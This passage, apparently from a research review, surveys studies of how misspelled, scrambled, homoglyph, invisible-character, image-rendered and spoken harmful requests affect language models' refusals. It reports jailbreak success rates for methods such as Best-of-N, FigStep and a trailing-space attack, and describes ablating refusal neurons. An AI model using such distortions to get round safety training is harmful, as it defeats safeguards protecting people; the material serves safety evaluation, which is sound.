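With *p* = 1% and *N* = 100, the chance of at least one success is 63%. With the 15% raw success rate from the worked example, it is 80% after ten attempts. To keep the chance below 1% over 100 attempts, *p* would have to be about one in 10,000, the same limit that Microsoft's researchers wanted in 2005 for the success rate of programs attacking CAPTCHAs.

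If a model fails on 1% of requests, a test of 100 requests will produce no failures 37% of the time. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 299 requests without a failure to keep the risk of wrongly certifying such a model below 5%.

Both formulas for repetition assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful for attacks. Suppose a 1% success rate arises because one request in 100 always works and the others never do. Repeating each request 100 times would still succeed for only 1% of requests, not 63%. Real requests probably fall between this case and the equal odds that the formulas assume, and any variation in difficulty brings the average below the formula's result. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, but a provider that notices the attempts can close the account.

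Repeating a request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of safe responses, 100 attempts at a request will produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, even if the model never fails. Judges can also disagree widely. When Nguyen and colleagues sent an older model, Llama 2, the same undistorted harmful requests 100 times each, the search for refusal phrases reported success for every request, while the AI judge reported it for half of them.

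## Misspelled, scrambled and disguised writing

Researchers have tested most ways of distorting typed text on harmless tasks and some on harmful requests, but rarely both with the same models. Finding a safety gap therefore often means combining separate studies. Most of the refusal tests used chatbots from 2023 and 2024 or small open models, which anyone can download and run.

Each of these distortions changes the tokens a model receives. The table shows the library sentence in several forms, with one plausible way of splitting *library* into tokens in each. Real splits differ between models.

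| Distortion | Sentence | Possible tokens for *library* |
|---|---|---|
| None | The library opens at nine on Saturday | library |
| Keyboard slips | The libraru opens at nine pn Saturday | libr · aru |
| Scrambled letters | The lbirray oenps at nnie on Staudray | l · bir · ray |
| Digits for letters | Th3 l1br4ry 0p3n5 47 n1n3 0n S47urd4y | l · 1 · br · 4 · ry |
| No vowels | Th lbrry pns t nn n Strdy | lb · r · ry |
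| Look-alike characters (Cyrillic *а* and *о*) | The librаry оpens аt nine оn Sаturdаy | libr · а · ry |
| Spaced letters | T h e l i b r a r y o p e n s … | l · i · b · r · a · r · y |
| Alternating capitals | ThE lIbRaRy OpEnS aT nInE oN sAtUrDaY | l · Ib · Ra · Ry |

### Typos and scrambled letters

Ordinary typing mistakes depend on the keyboard layout. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates the mistakes ten-finger typists make on keyboards for different languages and measures their effect on 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Both large and small models lost accuracy. Training models to follow instructions raised their accuracy on clean text but may have made the loss from typos worse. Safety training happens at the same stage, so typos could plausibly affect refusals too, but the study measured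 accuracy, not refusals.

Scrambling destroys less information than it seems to. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* trained three small versions of BERT, an early language model, from scratch on Wikipedia: one on clean text, one on words with their inner letters in alphabetical order, and one on words with all their letters in alphabetical order. The scrambled text reduced performance less than the researchers expected. Sorting all the letters makes *listen* and *silent* identical, and it makes 13,904 English word forms ambiguous, about ten times as many as sorting only the inner letters. Even so, an ordinary BERT chose the right word 97.0% of the time when the rest of the sentence was unscrambled.

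Chat models have to read scrambled words without such special training. According to *Word Form Matters*, they rely mainly on a word's form, in much the same way however badly it is scrambled, whereas people use context when the form isn't enough. A model may therefore fail to recognize a badly scrambled word that a person would guess from the sentence. This matters little when the scrambling is light. GPT-5.4 scored five points lower on reasoning problems with swapped letters, and other recent models would probably lose a similar amount.

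The best-known evidence on refusal comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025), which found that repeated attempts with random changes to harmful requests, such as shuffling and odd capitals, eventually got answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models. Success grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet several times, most recently with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

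A model that gives a harmful answer must have understood the request, so these were failures of safety rather than reading. But repeating an undistorted request also gives a model more chances to fail, so the distortion may explain only part of the attacks' success. How much misspelling weakens safety when a request is sent only once remains uncertain.

### Digits for letters and missing vowels

Wei and colleagues tested both of these forms in 2023, alongside codes that people can't read. They used 32 harmful requests based on material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered, refused, or met with an unclear reply.

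| Form | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 3% / 94% / 3% | 0% / 100% / 0% | 3% / 97% / 0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 9% / 84% / 6% | 0% / 100% / 0% | 6% / 91% / 3% |
| No vowels | 16% / 81% / 3% | 6% / 91% / 3% | 9% / 56% / 34% |
| Base64, request only | 9% / 88% / 3% | 0% / 97% / 3% | 0% / 53% / 47% |
| ROT13 | 16% / 22% / 62% | 3% / 6% / 91% | 6% / 19% / 75% |

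GPT-4 answered one plain request, three written with digits, three in this version of Base64 and five without vowels. Forms that people can read were therefore not obviously safer than a code, though differences this small could easily be chance. A stronger version of the Base64 attack reached 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude.

Wei and colleagues also had a larger set of 317 requests, written by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer in plain form. They tried only their three strongest attacks on this set, and the best of them succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and 89% against Claude. None of the three was a readable distortion, so those rates don't apply to replacing letters with digits or removing vowels.

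The vowel results fit what is known about human readers, who also struggle with dense abbreviations. In the library sentence, "at" becomes *t*, which could also be "it" or "to", and "on" becomes *n*, which could be "in", "an" or "no". GPT-3.5 gave unclear replies to a third of the requests without vowels, although it had correctly answered the one harmless question in that form. GPT-4 and Claude could mostly read these requests and answered slightly more of them than of the plain requests. This may reflect a real safety gap, but both models are now very old.

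#### Later tests with digits

Replacing letters with digits has since received more attention. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to ten open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On average, the models refused 98.0% of the plain English requests but only 47.8% of those with digits for letters. Of the replies to the digit versions, 51.8% were unrelated to the request and only 0.4% addressed it, so a test that counted every non-refusal as a successful attack would greatly overstate the attack's success. Among replies that either refused or addressed the request, the share that addressed it fell from 2.0% for plain English to 0.8% for the digit versions.

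By that measure there was no safety gap. But the models could work out the meaning of the text when a question required it, though they often didn't when they only had to reply. Bin Safi also showed them a rewritten request with four possible meanings and recorded which one they ranked highest. The models didn't have to write a reply, so they couldn't refuse. The test used digits as well as Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and script where the test worked, the models chose the correct meaning more than 76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

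Models refused more often in 11 of 15 combinations when they were asked to write the request out normally and then given their own version to answer. Refusals didn't rise in the other four, where the model rewrote the request badly or was already refusing nearly everything. The off-topic replies still count as reading failures here, because the model didn't interpret the message properly when it answered. They are milder failures, but a small change in how the model handles a message could turn them into refusals or harmful answers.

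A second study, *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026), sorted the replies in more detail and reached a similar result. Maddula gave five small open models 300 harmful requests in plain English and in six altered forms. The last column of the table is calculated from Maddula's counts and leaves out requests that a model misread and the few replies too garbled to classify.

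| Form | Complied | Handled safely | Misread | Complied, if understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Digits for letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% | 3.8% |
| Look-alike characters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% | 18.1% |
| Blocks of invisible characters | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% | 17.3% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% | 0.4% |

Some misreadings are easy to understand. One model read *573p-by-573p* ("step-by-step") as an image size of 573 by 573 pixels. The library sentence could cause the same kind of mistake, since "at" becomes *47*.

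The last column averages over several models, and digits changed which of them understood the requests, which explains most of the apparent gain in safety. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the plain requests and gave 85% of all the harmful answers in the study. It misread 84% of the requests with digits, so the "understood" requests came mainly from the other models, which nearly always refused. Mistral answered more than half of the few digit requests it may have understood.

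Gemma 2 9B behaved differently. It misread only 3% of the requests with digits, yet its compliance fell from 12.0% to 2.3%. It seems to have become more cautious about requests in this form. Maddula had also added emojis to the altered requests, so either the digits or the emojis could be responsible. The study included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether Gemma would also have refused those when they were altered in the same way.

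The reported share of misread requests is probably somewhat too high. A person checked 29 replies to digit, Base64 and mixed requests that the AI judge had labelled as misreadings, and agreed with only 19 of the labels. Six of the other ten replies looked like proper refusals. The two studies' results also differ for Llama 3.2 3B, which misread 42% of Maddula's digit requests but refused 88% of Bin Safi's. Maddula ran compressed versions of the models, which may read less well.

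For small models, then, digits mainly cause reading failure. GPT-OSS 20B, a larger open model that Maddula reported separately, gives some idea of what happens when reading improves. It misread 4.0% of the requests with digits. It complied with 1.7% of them (five requests) and 1.0% of the plain ones (three requests), which is no evidence of a gap in compliance.

### Look-alike characters

A *homoglyph* is a character that looks like another but has a different computer code, such as the Cyrillic *а* in the table above. A reader may see no change, but the tokenizer receives an unfamiliar string. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which replacing 10% of the characters with homoglyphs changed the tokenization 70% of the time.

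Models are nevertheless good at repairing such text. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) wanted homework questions that students could read but AI tools would get wrong. Their first attempts failed. ChatGPT and Gemini answered a standard question about irrational numbers even after the researchers had replaced nearly all its characters, which made it hard for people to read.

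The models relied partly on memory. When the researchers deleted an important word from the same question, the models filled it in, presumably because the question appeared often in their training data. So the researchers made small changes to well-known questions and wrote the changed part with a look-alike digit that the models didn't recognize. In a puzzle about an eight-gallon jug, they replaced the 8 with a character that looks like a 6. A person would try to solve the puzzle for six gallons, but Gemini kept solving it for eight.

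With this method they eventually got wrong answers from both ChatGPT and Gemini on all 69 text-only questions, usually at the first or second attempt. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose characters that the models had already failed to identify and kept trying until the answer was wrong. They also decided themselves which characters were readable. Still, the jug puzzle clearly shows a distortion that people can undo and a widely used chatbot can't. More distortion sometimes worked less well. When several look-alike sevens appeared in one sum, ChatGPT took them all for π and did the rest of the algebra correctly.

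A wrong digit can ruin a calculation, but a harmful request usually conveys its meaning through several words, so a model that misses one character may still recognize the harm. This fits Maddula's results, in which the models misread only 6.3% of the homoglyph requests, although these had far more replaced characters than the homework questions. No model complied significantly more often than it did in plain English, and Mistral complied much less. Llama 3.1 8B responded to the Cyrillic letters by writing Cyrillic in 23 of its 300 replies. These results show little sign of a safety gap, at least in small models.

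### Spaces, invisible characters and capitals

Typing a space between letters forces a model to read them one at a time. Large models can do this, as shown by the Qwen model that lost fewer than three points in arithmetic when every character was a separate token. Inserted characters are harder because the model must also work out which to ignore.

Zhuo and colleagues tested this with invisible characters, again hoping to deter cheating. A student would see a normal exam question, but copying it into a chatbot would also copy the hidden characters. Inserting one after every letter turns *the* from one token into six. The table shows how many school arithmetic problems two models solved.

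| Invisible characters after each letter | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| One | 57.5% | 88.5% |
| Three | 2.2% | 70.6% |

People can read these problems perfectly well, so at the highest level they work as a CAPTCHA against Qwen but not against DeepSeek. Adding a long introduction irrelevant to the solution made no difference to Qwen on clean text, but with one invisible character per letter it lowered the score from 57.5% to 22.3%. On the shorter problems, telling Qwen to remove the noise before solving them raised its score from 57.5% to 72.8%, so here too the model could read more than it did by default.

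Misleading fragments can reduce accuracy more than meaningless ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter *A* after each character, Qwen's accuracy fell to 3.2%, because the tokenizer joined the extra letters to their neighbours. Accuracy recovered when the researchers forced every character into its own token.

Maddula's test of refusals used invisible characters more sparingly, in blocks before and after the request. The words stayed whole, and the models misread almost nothing. Compliance with harmful requests fell in both Gemma models and in Mistral and hardly changed in the others, so this form produced no safety gap. The test doesn't show how a strong model would treat a harmful request with a hidden character after every letter.

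*Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) studied how letter case affects *attention*, the process by which a model gives some tokens more weight than others when interpreting a text. When part of a lowercase text was in capitals or alternating case, every model that answered without reasoning first gave that part more weight. This didn't reliably improve the answers, and alternating case could make them worse. Reasoning before answering reduced the effect. The tests covered knowledge questions and reading comprehension, so they didn't measure how capitals alone affect refusals.

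#### One space in the wrong place

In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) report the effect of adding a single space to the end of a model's input, which they discovered through a mistake in another experiment. They sent 100 harmful requests to eight open models with and without the space, and counted every reply that lacked a stock refusal phrase as harmful.

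| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco 7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon 7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT 7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that the space worked against six of the eight models, but only the first four changed greatly. Falcon was already answering most of the requests, and MPT's rate rose by only six points. Counting refusal phrases can exaggerate success, but when the researchers read ten replies from each model, they agreed with the count in 74 of 80 cases.

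The request was unchanged and the models could plainly read it, so this is a real safety gap. But it isn't a readable distortion in the usual sense, because the space came at the end of the template, the fixed text that chat software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking. A user would not reproduce it just by typing an extra space into a chatbot. The result shows how closely some refusals of that period depended on the exact format used in training, and the two Llama models show that this dependence was avoidable even then.

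### Ordinary users

Many people write in ways that look like distortions to a model, even though they aren't trying to get around its safety training. Arabic speakers often type in Latin letters and digits, a style called Arabizi, and many Hindi speakers write in Latin letters too. Bin Safi tested Arabizi and ITRANS, a standard system for writing Hindi in Latin letters.

| Reply | Arabic script | Arabizi | Hindi script | Hindi in Latin letters |
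|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 93.2% | 25.4% | 92.5% | 31.8% |
| On topic | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| Off topic | 1.2% | 64.2% | 1.4% | 57.5% |
| Unusable | 0.1% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The models mostly failed to read Arabizi requests properly. Across the ten models, the ones that responded sensibly to harmless Arabizi more often also refused harmful Arabizi more often, with a correlation of 0.96. An Arabic speaker who asks a small model an innocent question in Arabizi will probably get a response about something else.

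The reading failure may also hide a safety gap. If off-topic and unusable replies are excluded, the on-topic share rises from about 6% to 16% for Arabic and 21% for Hindi. However, on-topic replies include harmless warnings. Only 116 of the 548 on-topic replies in the whole study, including those in ordinary scripts, contained specific and usable harmful detail.

The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, could read most of the Arabizi requests, since it either refused or addressed 88% of them. But it refused only 74%, compared with 97% in Arabic script. It gave usable harmful detail in 4.0% of Arabizi cases, the highest rate of any model. Bin Safi suggests that stronger models may show the same pattern, with better reading exposing weaknesses in safety training. However, one model is weak evidence for a trend, and a stronger model might just as easily refuse more.

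#### Slang and dialect

Slang and dialect change word choice as well as spelling, so they are only loosely comparable with the other forms. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested 17 systems, including GPT-5.5, on harmful requests reworded in 20 ways. On average, the systems fulfilled 17.0% of the original requests and 13.4% of the reworded ones, but 26.1% of those in slang. The lower average for reworded requests could mean better refusals or more misreading, but the slang result is easier to interpret because a system has to understand a request to fulfil it. The slang result is the clearest sign of a gap in recent models, although an average over 17 systems doesn't show how GPT-5.5 behaved.

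Dialect can affect refusals even when the writer wants nothing harmful. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares prompts that state the user's identity with prompts that only suggest it through African American English or Singlish, the English of Singapore. Models refused the dialect prompts much less often, and for political prompts the risk of refusal fell from 8.2% to almost zero. The researchers describe this as a collapse of the safeguards, but it could partly be an improvement if stating an identity had been causing models to refuse harmless prompts.

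The effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge people's character from their tweets. Llama 3.1 8B refused 42% of the prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English, usually objecting to profiling individuals. Two other models refused almost none in either dialect. When a prompt contained both versions of a tweet, Llama refused 11% of the time.

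## Text shown as a picture, and distorted speech

A model that refuses a typed request might answer the same request when it comes as a photographed note or a voice message, because these, unlike misspellings and slang, don't reach the model as typed characters.

### How a model reads words in an image

A vision-language model's encoder turns patches of an image into image tokens, none of which stands for a particular word. To read a picture of the sentence *The library opens at nine on Saturday*, the model has to identify the words from patches that may each contain several letters or only part of one.

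Many vision-language models began as text-only models, and developers later added an image encoder. If a model's refusals respond to the tokens of typed words, image tokens with the same meaning may not trigger them. But the model has to work out what the words mean before it can act on them, and after that its refusals could work normally.

FigStep, a 2023 attack that presented harmful requests as pictures of text, succeeded 82.5% of the time on six open models, according to Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg's *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026).

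### Typed prompts against pictures of them

A large test from April 2026 had quite different results. Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026), in *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, gave four models 1,000 harmful prompts, both as typed text and as images of black letters on a white background. They used twelve letter sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. They also compared ten versions of the 20-pixel images, one unaltered and nine blurred, rotated or otherwise changed. The table gives attack success rates.

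| Form | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |
| Image, 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |
| Image, 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| Image, 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |

Text shown as an image succeeded much less often than typed text against GPT-4o and Claude, and it did not beat typed text on any model at any letter size. The success rates for typed text are high because every prompt already contained a jailbreak. The researchers also turned off the providers' filters for the three commercial models.

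Much of the difference comes from one kind of jailbreak. Nearly a quarter of the prompts relied on strings of characters that a computer had found by trial and error. These strings make little sense to a person and probably work only as exact sequences of text tokens, which a picture doesn't preserve. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that such prompts succeeded against GPT-4o 76.4% of the time when typed and 4.9% of the time as images. They account for more than half of GPT-4o's overall drop in success rate.

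But prompts in ordinary language also lost much of their effect when shown as pictures. The success rate of written jailbreaks, the largest group, fell from 42.8% to 21.0% on Claude. Claude may have recognized the harm more often in pictures, or become more suspicious of pictures in general. The test had no harmless requests, so it can't separate these explanations.

Claude complied more often with 10-pixel letters (21.6%) than with 20-pixel letters (16.4%), although smaller letters should be no easier to read. Claude may refuse slightly less reliably when the type is small. But a second set of results for the unaltered 20-pixel images gave 18.0% for Claude, and 43.4% instead of 48.2% for Qwen, so chance could explain much of the difference.

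Grey backgrounds, inverted colours, low contrast and added noise changed the rates by at most about three points. Tilting the image by 30 degrees cut Claude's rate from 18.0% to 8.3% and Mistral's from 74.5% to 37.7%, but left GPT-4o's unchanged. People read letters tilted that far with almost no errors. Nobody tested people on these images, though, and the smallest type and heaviest blur were probably hard for them to read too.

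#### Predicting success from distance

The researchers also looked for a measurement that would predict which images succeed. An embedding model turns a text or an image into a vector, a list of numbers, and gives similar meanings similar vectors. The researchers scaled the vectors of the image and its text to length 1 and measured the distance between them:

*d* = ‖*image* ÷ ‖*image*‖ − *text* ÷ ‖*text*‖‖.

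A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way, and about 1.41 means they are at right angles. With one embedding model, the average distance was 1.265 at 6 pixels and 1.115 at 20. Across the twelve sizes, success tended to be higher when the distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 depending on the two models involved.

The distance seems mainly to measure whether a machine can read the image. Between 10 and 28 pixels, where Mistral could already read the text, the distance kept falling, from 1.192 to 1.090, but Mistral's success rate stayed between 72.6% and 75.5%.

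### Sorting the failures

Balakrishnan and Mendapara then looked at why some images failed. For each of five hard-to-read forms, they picked 50 prompts that had worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both as degraded images. At 6 pixels, 35 of GPT-4o's 50 failures were reading failures and only 10 were refusals. The rest were misreadings or answers that missed the point. With text rotated 90 degrees, 12 were reading failures and 28 were refusals.

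So the success rate of 0.3% at 6 pixels is weak evidence about GPT-4o's safety training. The tiny type protected the model by being hard to read, and a model with sharper vision would lose that protection. In a further experiment, small computed changes to the degraded images made more of them readable to the models. This led mainly to more refusals from GPT-4o at 6 pixels, but to more harmful answers in some other cases.

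### Written words and depicted harm

Pictures can also show something harmful without any words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared such pictures with pictures of text in ten open models. They started with 472 harmful requests and combined three kinds of typed message with eight image conditions. Some images showed a harmful scene, and others showed the request itself in standard, handwritten or poster lettering. One kind of message was neutral, asking for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, so any harm had to come from the image.

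With the neutral message, all ten models refused written requests more often than harmful scenes. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the written requests but only 57.8% of the scenes. Refusals depended mostly on the text a model could read in an image, rather than the harm the image depicted. Even irrelevant text could trigger refusals. When a harmful request appeared in the image beside an unrelated harmless question, the models refused 11% to 60% of the time, compared with at most 6% for the question alone.

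In a rough comparison based on these results, the models refused an average of 92.6% of the requests when typed and 87.5% when shown as images of easily readable lettering. Eight models refused less often with images and two refused more often. The refusal rate of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking fell the most, from 79.2% to 61.7%.

That suggests a safety gap of about five points, but the true gap could well be smaller. The researchers chose requests that models consistently refuse when typed, which favours the typed version. They also classed every response as either refusal or compliance, so a harmless answer from a model that misread the image counted as compliance.

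#### Neurons for typed text and for images

Li and colleagues then searched each model for the neurons that produce refusals, using "neuron" to mean one of roughly a million values computed inside the language model. They first looked for neurons whose values differed between harmful requests that the model refused and safe requests that it answered. They then set each of these neurons to its average value for safe requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. Other neurons can take over when one is disabled, so they disabled the ones they had found and searched again, for up to three rounds.

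In each model, they found between 48 and 130 such neurons for typed requests, less than 0.01% of the total, and between zero and nine for harmful pictures. Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of directly typed harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, and refusals of harmful scenes with the neutral message by about 20 points. Disabling the visual neurons had no consistent effect.

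Refusals of images therefore depend partly on the same neurons as refusals of typed text. This fits the results for lettering, since words a model reads in an image can trigger the refusals it learned for typed words. A harmful scene without words seems to trigger those refusals less reliably.

The models may still have separate visual safeguards that this search could not find. The search did not cover the vision encoder, and a further analysis suggested that visual refusals are spread over many neurons. In some models, disabling the text neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" rather than the decision to refuse.

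### The effect of a blank image

An image can affect refusals even when it is unrelated to the request. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiTrust*, found that irrelevant images made models' behaviour unstable. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, measured how a plain white image affects refusals. They tested 17 open models on 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. Five of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 22 settings.

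They separated a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones from its general readiness to refuse. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that it refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Then

separation = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

threshold = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

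Without an image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of the harmful requests and 20.9% of the harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%. The model could still distinguish the two kinds of request about as well as before (its separation went from 1.11 to 1.12), but its threshold for refusing rose from 0.25 to 1.10, so it refused far fewer of both.

Other models became stricter. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%, and its refusals of harmful ones from 90.1% to 96.8%. The blank image clearly shifted the refusal threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making models stricter in ten and looser in seven. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect. Neutral text of the same length usually did not, so the longer input alone can't explain most of the shifts.

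The image seems to act late, when the model is about to answer. These language models process text from left to right, so an image placed after a request can't change how the model processed the request, but refusals still shifted. When the researchers prevented later tokens from using the image, the shift shrank or disappeared in four of the five models they tested.

#### Do the two studies conflict?

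Zhang and colleagues write that their results contradict Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the typed request, not the image. The disagreement is partly due to the teams' different choices of requests. Li's team used requests that the models nearly always refused when typed, which left little room for refusals to rise. Even so, a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals from 85.6% to 95.6% in that study and lowered GLM-4.1V's from 79.2% to 71.8%. Both findings can be true because readable words largely determine which requests a model treats as harmful, while the presence of an image changes how readily it refuses, especially for borderline requests.

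The blank-image result means that when refusals differ between typed text and text in an image, the cause may be the lettering or simply the presence of an image. Zhang and colleagues recommend also testing typed requests with a blank image attached. Balakrishnan and Mendapara did not run this control, so the presence of an image could explain part of the difference they found. However, Zhang's team tested only open models, so we can't tell from their results which way GPT-4o or Claude would shift.

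### What makes an image attack work?

Attack images often combine lettering with photographs, drawings or a grid of smaller pictures. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested which of these features matters by running four published kinds of attack on five models, using 313 harmful requests.

Unlike the April test, this test included an unrelated image as a control. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the requests when they were typed alone, to none when an unrelated image came with them, and to 28.4% with one of the composite attack images. So the content or layout of the attack image had a large effect beyond that of simply adding an image.

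The researchers could link only one effect to a single property, and only in one model. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate fell by 12 percentage points when the pictures in the composite no longer matched the topic of the request. More varied pictures had no detectable effect. In Gemma 3 4B, a difference in white space and borders was associated with a 19-point gap that the researchers had not set out to study. Success rates from different image attacks are hard to compare when details like that make such a difference.

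They also retested FigStep, which succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13% on Qwen3-VL-8B, 29% on Gemma 3 4B and 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Pictures of plain text are therefore now a weak attack on those two commercial models but still a strong one on at least one open model. A method that uses mirror writing reached 81% on GPT-4o but 2% on Claude. People can read mirror writing, though not quickly, and the method also depends on its typed message, so the mirroring alone may not explain its success.

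### How models process speech

Some speech systems transcribe a recording and pass the text to a language model, as Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*. In these systems, an accent or a noisy room can affect the answer only by causing transcription errors. Other models process the sound more directly, so they receive the voice along with the words. A change of voice could affect whether they refuse a request, even if they recognize every word.

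Some models refuse harmful requests in clear speech about as reliably as in text. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that refusal rates for openly harmful requests remained high when the requests moved from text to audio, and rose for the Gemini models. In two small open models, Aloufi and colleagues found that safety performance fell compared with typed text, by about 22% in Phi-4-Multimodal and 31% in Qwen2-Audio. They counted only requests that the models had understood, so misheard words should not explain the unsafe answers, which made up 9.9% of Phi-4's responses and 11.4% of Qwen2-Audio's.

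Most of these experiments use synthetic voices. For a more natural test, *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) used volunteers' recordings of harmful or stereotyped statements in five languages, each followed by a short typed question. In other versions, the whole request was typed and the recording contained only silence, background noise or a babble of voices. The researchers labelled a response "safe by accident" if it was harmless only because the model had misunderstood. The table shows five of the eight models they tested. "Controversial" covers responses that were neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful.

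| Model | Unsafe | Controversial | Safe by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime-2 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 3.4% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 16.1% | 16.8% | 4.8% |
| Voxtral | 21.9% | 18.4% | 0.8% |

GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate, but misunderstood about one request in ten. Leaving those requests out raises its unsafe rate only from 1.1% to 1.2%, so the low rate was mostly not due to misunderstanding.

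Recordings without any speech had an effect similar to blank images. Most of the open models gave unsafe or controversial answers to a typed request more often when such a recording came with it. For Voxtral, the increase was as much as 20 points. Spoken statements generally had a larger effect.

### Accent, speed, pitch and noise

The evidence on accents is mixed. Savoldi and colleagues compared native and non-native English speakers and found negligible or statistically unclear differences in five of the eight models. The strongest effect was in GPT-realtime-2, which gave more "safe by accident" responses to non-native speakers. These responses reflect a failure to understand the speech rather than a weaker refusal. The sample was small, so the study could have missed modest effects.

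Tests with synthetic accents, including a 2025 study by Roh and colleagues that Savoldi's team cites, have found larger differences. Aloufi and colleagues used the same prompts in six accents and found that the severity of unsafe answers varied by accent. The gap was widest between African and British or American accents in Phi-4, and between Indian and American or Australian accents in Qwen2-Audio. Synthetic accents may have oddities that real voices lack, so these results may not apply to ordinary users.

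*Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) changed the speed and pitch of recordings, added noise and imitated celebrity accents, but no edit raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o's audio model by as much as 1.7%. The test included speech at one and a half times its normal speed, which most people could probably still follow. But café noise sharply reduced other models' scores in Chong's listening test, so some harmful requests may fail under heavy noise because the model can't make them out, not because of its safety training.

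The voice can also affect over-refusal, and as with blank images, the same change can make one model stricter and another looser. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), faster speech led Gemini 2.5 to refuse more requests that sounded risky but were harmless, while MiMo-V2-Omni refused fewer. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of such requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one.

#### Measuring comprehension and refusal together

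Few studies of distorted speech separate a model's misunderstandings from its refusals. Aloufi's and Savoldi's teams did, but neither reported both transcription accuracy and refusal rates for the same harmful recordings at different speeds, pitches or noise levels. Without both measurements, nobody can calculate a safety gap for those distortions.

The closest study concerns speech that mixes two languages, which only people who know both can follow easily. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested nine models on 100 harmful requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in mixtures of two of these languages. A deflection is a response that neither refuses nor addresses the request.

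| Speech | Refused | Deflected | Complied | Complied, without deflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language | 81.5% | 2.0% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| English and another language | 79.3% | 3.7% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Two languages other than English | 69.8% | 9.3% | 20.9% | 23.1% |

The last column is calculated from the averages in the other columns. If deflections are mostly misunderstandings, mixing two languages other than English produced a safety gap of about six points. The estimate is uncertain because deflection and compliance were hard to tell apart. For these mixtures, the AI judge agreed with human labels only 76.7% of the time, and most disagreements were about that distinction.

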